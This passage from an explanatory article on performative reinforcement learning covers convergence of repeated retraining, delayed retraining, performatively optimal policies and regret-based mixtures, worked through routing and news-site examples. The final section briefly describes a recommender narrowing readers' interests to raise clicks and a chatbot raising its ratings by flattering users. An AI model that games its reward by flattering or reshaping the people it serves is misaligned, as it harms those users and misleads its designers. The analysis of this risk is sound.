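cut off at 0 and 1. A change in p therefore changes p′ by 1/(2λ) times as much, in the opposite direction. At λ = 1, the share starts at 0 and goes to 80%, 40%, 60%, 50% and 55%, halving its distance from 53.3% each time. At λ = 0.4, each change is larger than the one before, and the app still flips between the two roads.

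The general proof also shows that each retraining shrinks the distance to a stable point by a fixed factor, but it has an extra difficulty. When the transitions respond, the set of occupancies that any policy can achieve changes too. Mandal and colleagues deal with this by analysing an equivalent problem, the dual, whose constraints do not move. With S states, they prove convergence if

λ > 12 · S^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5S · ε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

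This condition is sufficient but much stricter than necessary. In the routing example, treated as a single step with γ = 0, it requires a λ of about 17, although anything above 0.5 works. With ten states and γ = 0.9, the formula multiplies ε_p by about 190 million.

A large penalty also changes the split that retraining reaches. At λ = 17, the app sends 50.3% of drivers down road A almost regardless of the roads' rewards. Drivers happen to benefit, averaging 0.45 instead of 0.40, because an even split is closer to the optimum than the stable share is. If road B's reward were 0.9, however, the stable share would be 10% and drivers would average 0.90. Retraining with λ = 1 would then put 37% of them on road A and lower the average to 0.80.

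Mandal and colleagues tested convergence in a simulated grid. The learner steers towards a goal, with a penalty of 0.01 for entering an ordinary square and 0.5 for the worst ones. Other agents respond to each new policy by overriding some of its moves, incurring a penalty of 0.05 each time. A parameter β sets how sharply they respond. At β = 10, an advantage of 0.01 raises the odds of an action by about 10%, and at β = 200 it multiplies them by about 7. With λ = 1, retraining did not converge at β = 200. With β = 10, it converged only when λ was large enough, and larger values made it converge faster. Small gradient steps in place of full retraining also worked, but large steps diverged. These results agree with the theory, but they mainly measure how much the policy changed between rounds, so they provide little evidence about how good the final policies were.

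Those runs gave the learner complete information about each new environment. In practice, its only data on the new environment comes from rollouts of the policy it has just deployed, so every retraining has the difficulties of learning from logged data. The proof for this case assumes that the deployed policy at least occasionally does whatever the next policy will do often. It also requires 16 times as many samples each time the permitted distance from the stable policy is halved.

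Real problems also have too many states to list. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) proves that retraining converges when a modest number of features determines the rewards and transitions, at a speed that does not depend on the number of states. But the theorem requires the sensitivity of the transitions to the policy to stay below a fixed limit, however large the penalty λ is.

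### People who adjust slowly

An environment can adjust gradually to a new policy, as when drivers take time to learn that a road has become crowded. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting each new environment depend on the previous one as well as on the deployed policy. It compares retraining after every round with delayed retraining, which keeps the same policy for k rounds and then uses data from the last of them. If 90% of the environment's remaining distance from its final state is left after each round, 35% of the original distance is left after ten rounds and 10% after 22.

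Delayed retraining throws away most of the data. The paper's new method, mixed delayed retraining, uses all k rounds but takes more samples from the recent ones. With three rounds and a growth factor of 1.1, the rounds supply 30%, 33% and 37% of the samples, from oldest to newest. In a version of the grid experiment with 20 trials per method, mixed delayed retraining settled faster than both alternatives, whether the other agents moved 50% or 15% of the way to their new response each round. The comparison measures the distance from each run's own final behaviour, so a method could do well on it and still settle on a worse policy.

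In theory, when the environment depends only weakly on the current policy, delayed retraining needs a weaker penalty than retraining every round. But this compares two sufficient conditions, so the order can reverse in a particular environment. Suppose drivers move 15% of the way to the app's latest recommendation each round, and λ = 0.1. Retraining every round then settles quickly, because traffic moves only a little between corrections. If the app instead waits for traffic to adjust fully before retraining, its recommendation flips between the two roads forever.

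### Aiming at the optimum

Retraining stops at a stable policy because it does not measure how changes to the policy affect the environment. The method in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) measures this effect by deploying pairs of slightly altered policies, letting the environment respond to each, and comparing the returns.

At the stable share of 60%, the app would try 55% and 65%. Drivers average 0.4275 at 55% and 0.3675 at 65%, so the app should send fewer of them down road A. At 30%, trials of 25% and 35% both give 0.4875, so the search stops at the optimum.

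With many states and actions, a policy can be better than all its close neighbours and still not be the best. Chen and Huang rule this out by adding a bonus for random choices. If the bonus is strong enough relative to the environment's response, and the response is smooth, any policy that small changes cannot improve is optimal for the return plus the bonus. However, the bonus can change which policy is best. With the bonus coefficient of 0.5 from their experiment, the best share on road A moves from 30% to about 40%, where drivers average 0.48. In their simulation, the method reached higher returns than repeated retraining, whether or not the bonus was counted.

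The method needs many deployments. Halving the permitted error multiplies the required number of policy evaluations by about 16, and no evaluation can finish until the environment has responded to the policy. If traffic took a week to adjust, a thousand evaluations in one city would take about 19 years.

### Environments that respond abruptly

The sensitivity conditions fail when a small change in a policy pushes someone across a threshold. Farina and Perdomo mention public schools in Wisconsin, which offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff graduate much more often than students just above it. Even when the response to a policy is smooth, if it is also strong, finding a single stable model is as hard as a class of problems with no known efficient algorithm.

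Farina and Perdomo's solution is to choose at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable if no single fixed model would have done better, on average, on the data that the mixture produced. Regret is the amount by which the best fixed model would have done better. Many standard algorithms keep average regret close to zero over a long run, whatever data they receive. Farina and Perdomo prove that an even mixture of all the models such an algorithm deploys is therefore close to stable, regardless of how people respond.

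In the example with no stable model, retraining on all past outcomes instead of only the latest makes the predictions converge. They become 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. Pooling the data does not help the navigation app, because its best choice is still to send everyone down the same road. It would choose road A in 60% of rounds and average 0.16, although either road, chosen every time under the same conditions, would have averaged 0.40.

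The app needs an algorithm that shifts traffic gradually, such as Hedge, the exponential rule under which circling replaced racing in the CoastRunners illustration. Circling always had a higher reward than racing, but the reward for taking road A falls as its traffic increases. With a step size η of 1 and an even initial split, road A's share of traffic reaches 59.4% after ten updates and continues towards 60%.

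In the routing example, only the rewards respond to the policy. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that mixtures can fail when the transitions respond as well. In its counterexample, an agent must survive several stages to earn any reward. At each stage it picks between a safe action and one that may end the run, and the environment assigns these roles in whichever way is worse for the deployed policy. The table gives the chance of surviving two stages when the unsafe action ends the run half the time.

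| Policy | First action safe | Second action safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 100% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Always the second action | 25% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Even chance at each stage | 56.25% | 56.25% | 56.25% |

No policy survives more than 56.25% of the time in the environment it produces. But however often each environment occurs, one of the two constant policies survives at least 62.5% of the time on average. So whatever policy is used, one of the constant policies would have survived more often in the environments that policy produced. With ten stages, the 56.25% maximum falls to about 6% and the 62.5% minimum to about 50%.

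The problem comes from multiplying chances across stages. The average of 1 × 1 and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.625, whereas 0.75 × 0.75 is only 0.5625. With one stage, all three policies would average 75% and there would be no problem. Changing only the rewards cannot cause the problem, because a fixed policy visits the same states whatever the rewards are, so its average return depends only on the average reward.

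Mandal offers two weaker guarantees. Local stability requires only that no slight change to the deployed policies would help, so the constant policies in the table do not disqualify a mixture of nearly even policies. A version of Hedge that weights each state by how often the policy visits it achieves local stability in any environment, however abruptly the rewards and transitions respond to the policy. But with ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, bringing the gap below 1% of the maximum return could take about 7 million deployments.

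The other guarantee covers all alternative policies but requires the transition probabilities to stay within ε_P of some reference. They may change abruptly within that range, and the rewards may respond to the policy in any way. The gap then falls to at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³. This bound guarantees almost nothing when γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, because it equals 9 and the maximum return is 10.

Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable. The survival example gives a minimum proportional to ε_P², even for a learner that knows every environment exactly. Mandal also proves a larger minimum, proportional to ε_P, but only for learners with limited data. With 20 actions and the same γ and ε_P, this larger minimum is about 0.01 and applies up to about 8,300 rollouts. The true limit could lie anywhere between these minimums and 9.

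### What a stable policy may have done to people

The test for stability compares policies only in the environment that the deployed policy has already produced. Suppose readers click on 60% of the political stories a site shows them and a share 0.5 + 0.4s of the sports stories, where s is the share of sport on the site. If the site shows only politics, sport would get clicks 50% of the time, so showing only politics is stable. If it shows only sport, readers form a habit and click on 90% of the sports stories, so showing only sport is also stable. Retraining keeps whichever of these policies it reaches, much as the simulated news site usually ended up with a single type of reader. A site can therefore pass the test because it has narrowed its readers' interests.

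Aiming for the performatively optimal policy can make this worse. Counting the policy's own effect reduces congestion on the roads, but on the news site it favours showing only sport, because readers with a sport habit click more. Krueger and colleagues tried to keep this incentive hidden from their learners, whereas a performatively optimal policy takes full account of it.

Both definitions also use only the given reward, with no separate term for what the designer wants. If clicks are a poor proxy for what readers value, a policy can therefore be stable and optimal but bad for readers. In addition, r_π does not distinguish between reasons for a change in reward. The reward for using a road may fall because the road is full, and a chatbot's ratings may rise because it has flattered a user. Both changes are responses to the policy and enter r_π in the same way, so the designer has to decide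 which responses should count in the policy's favour.
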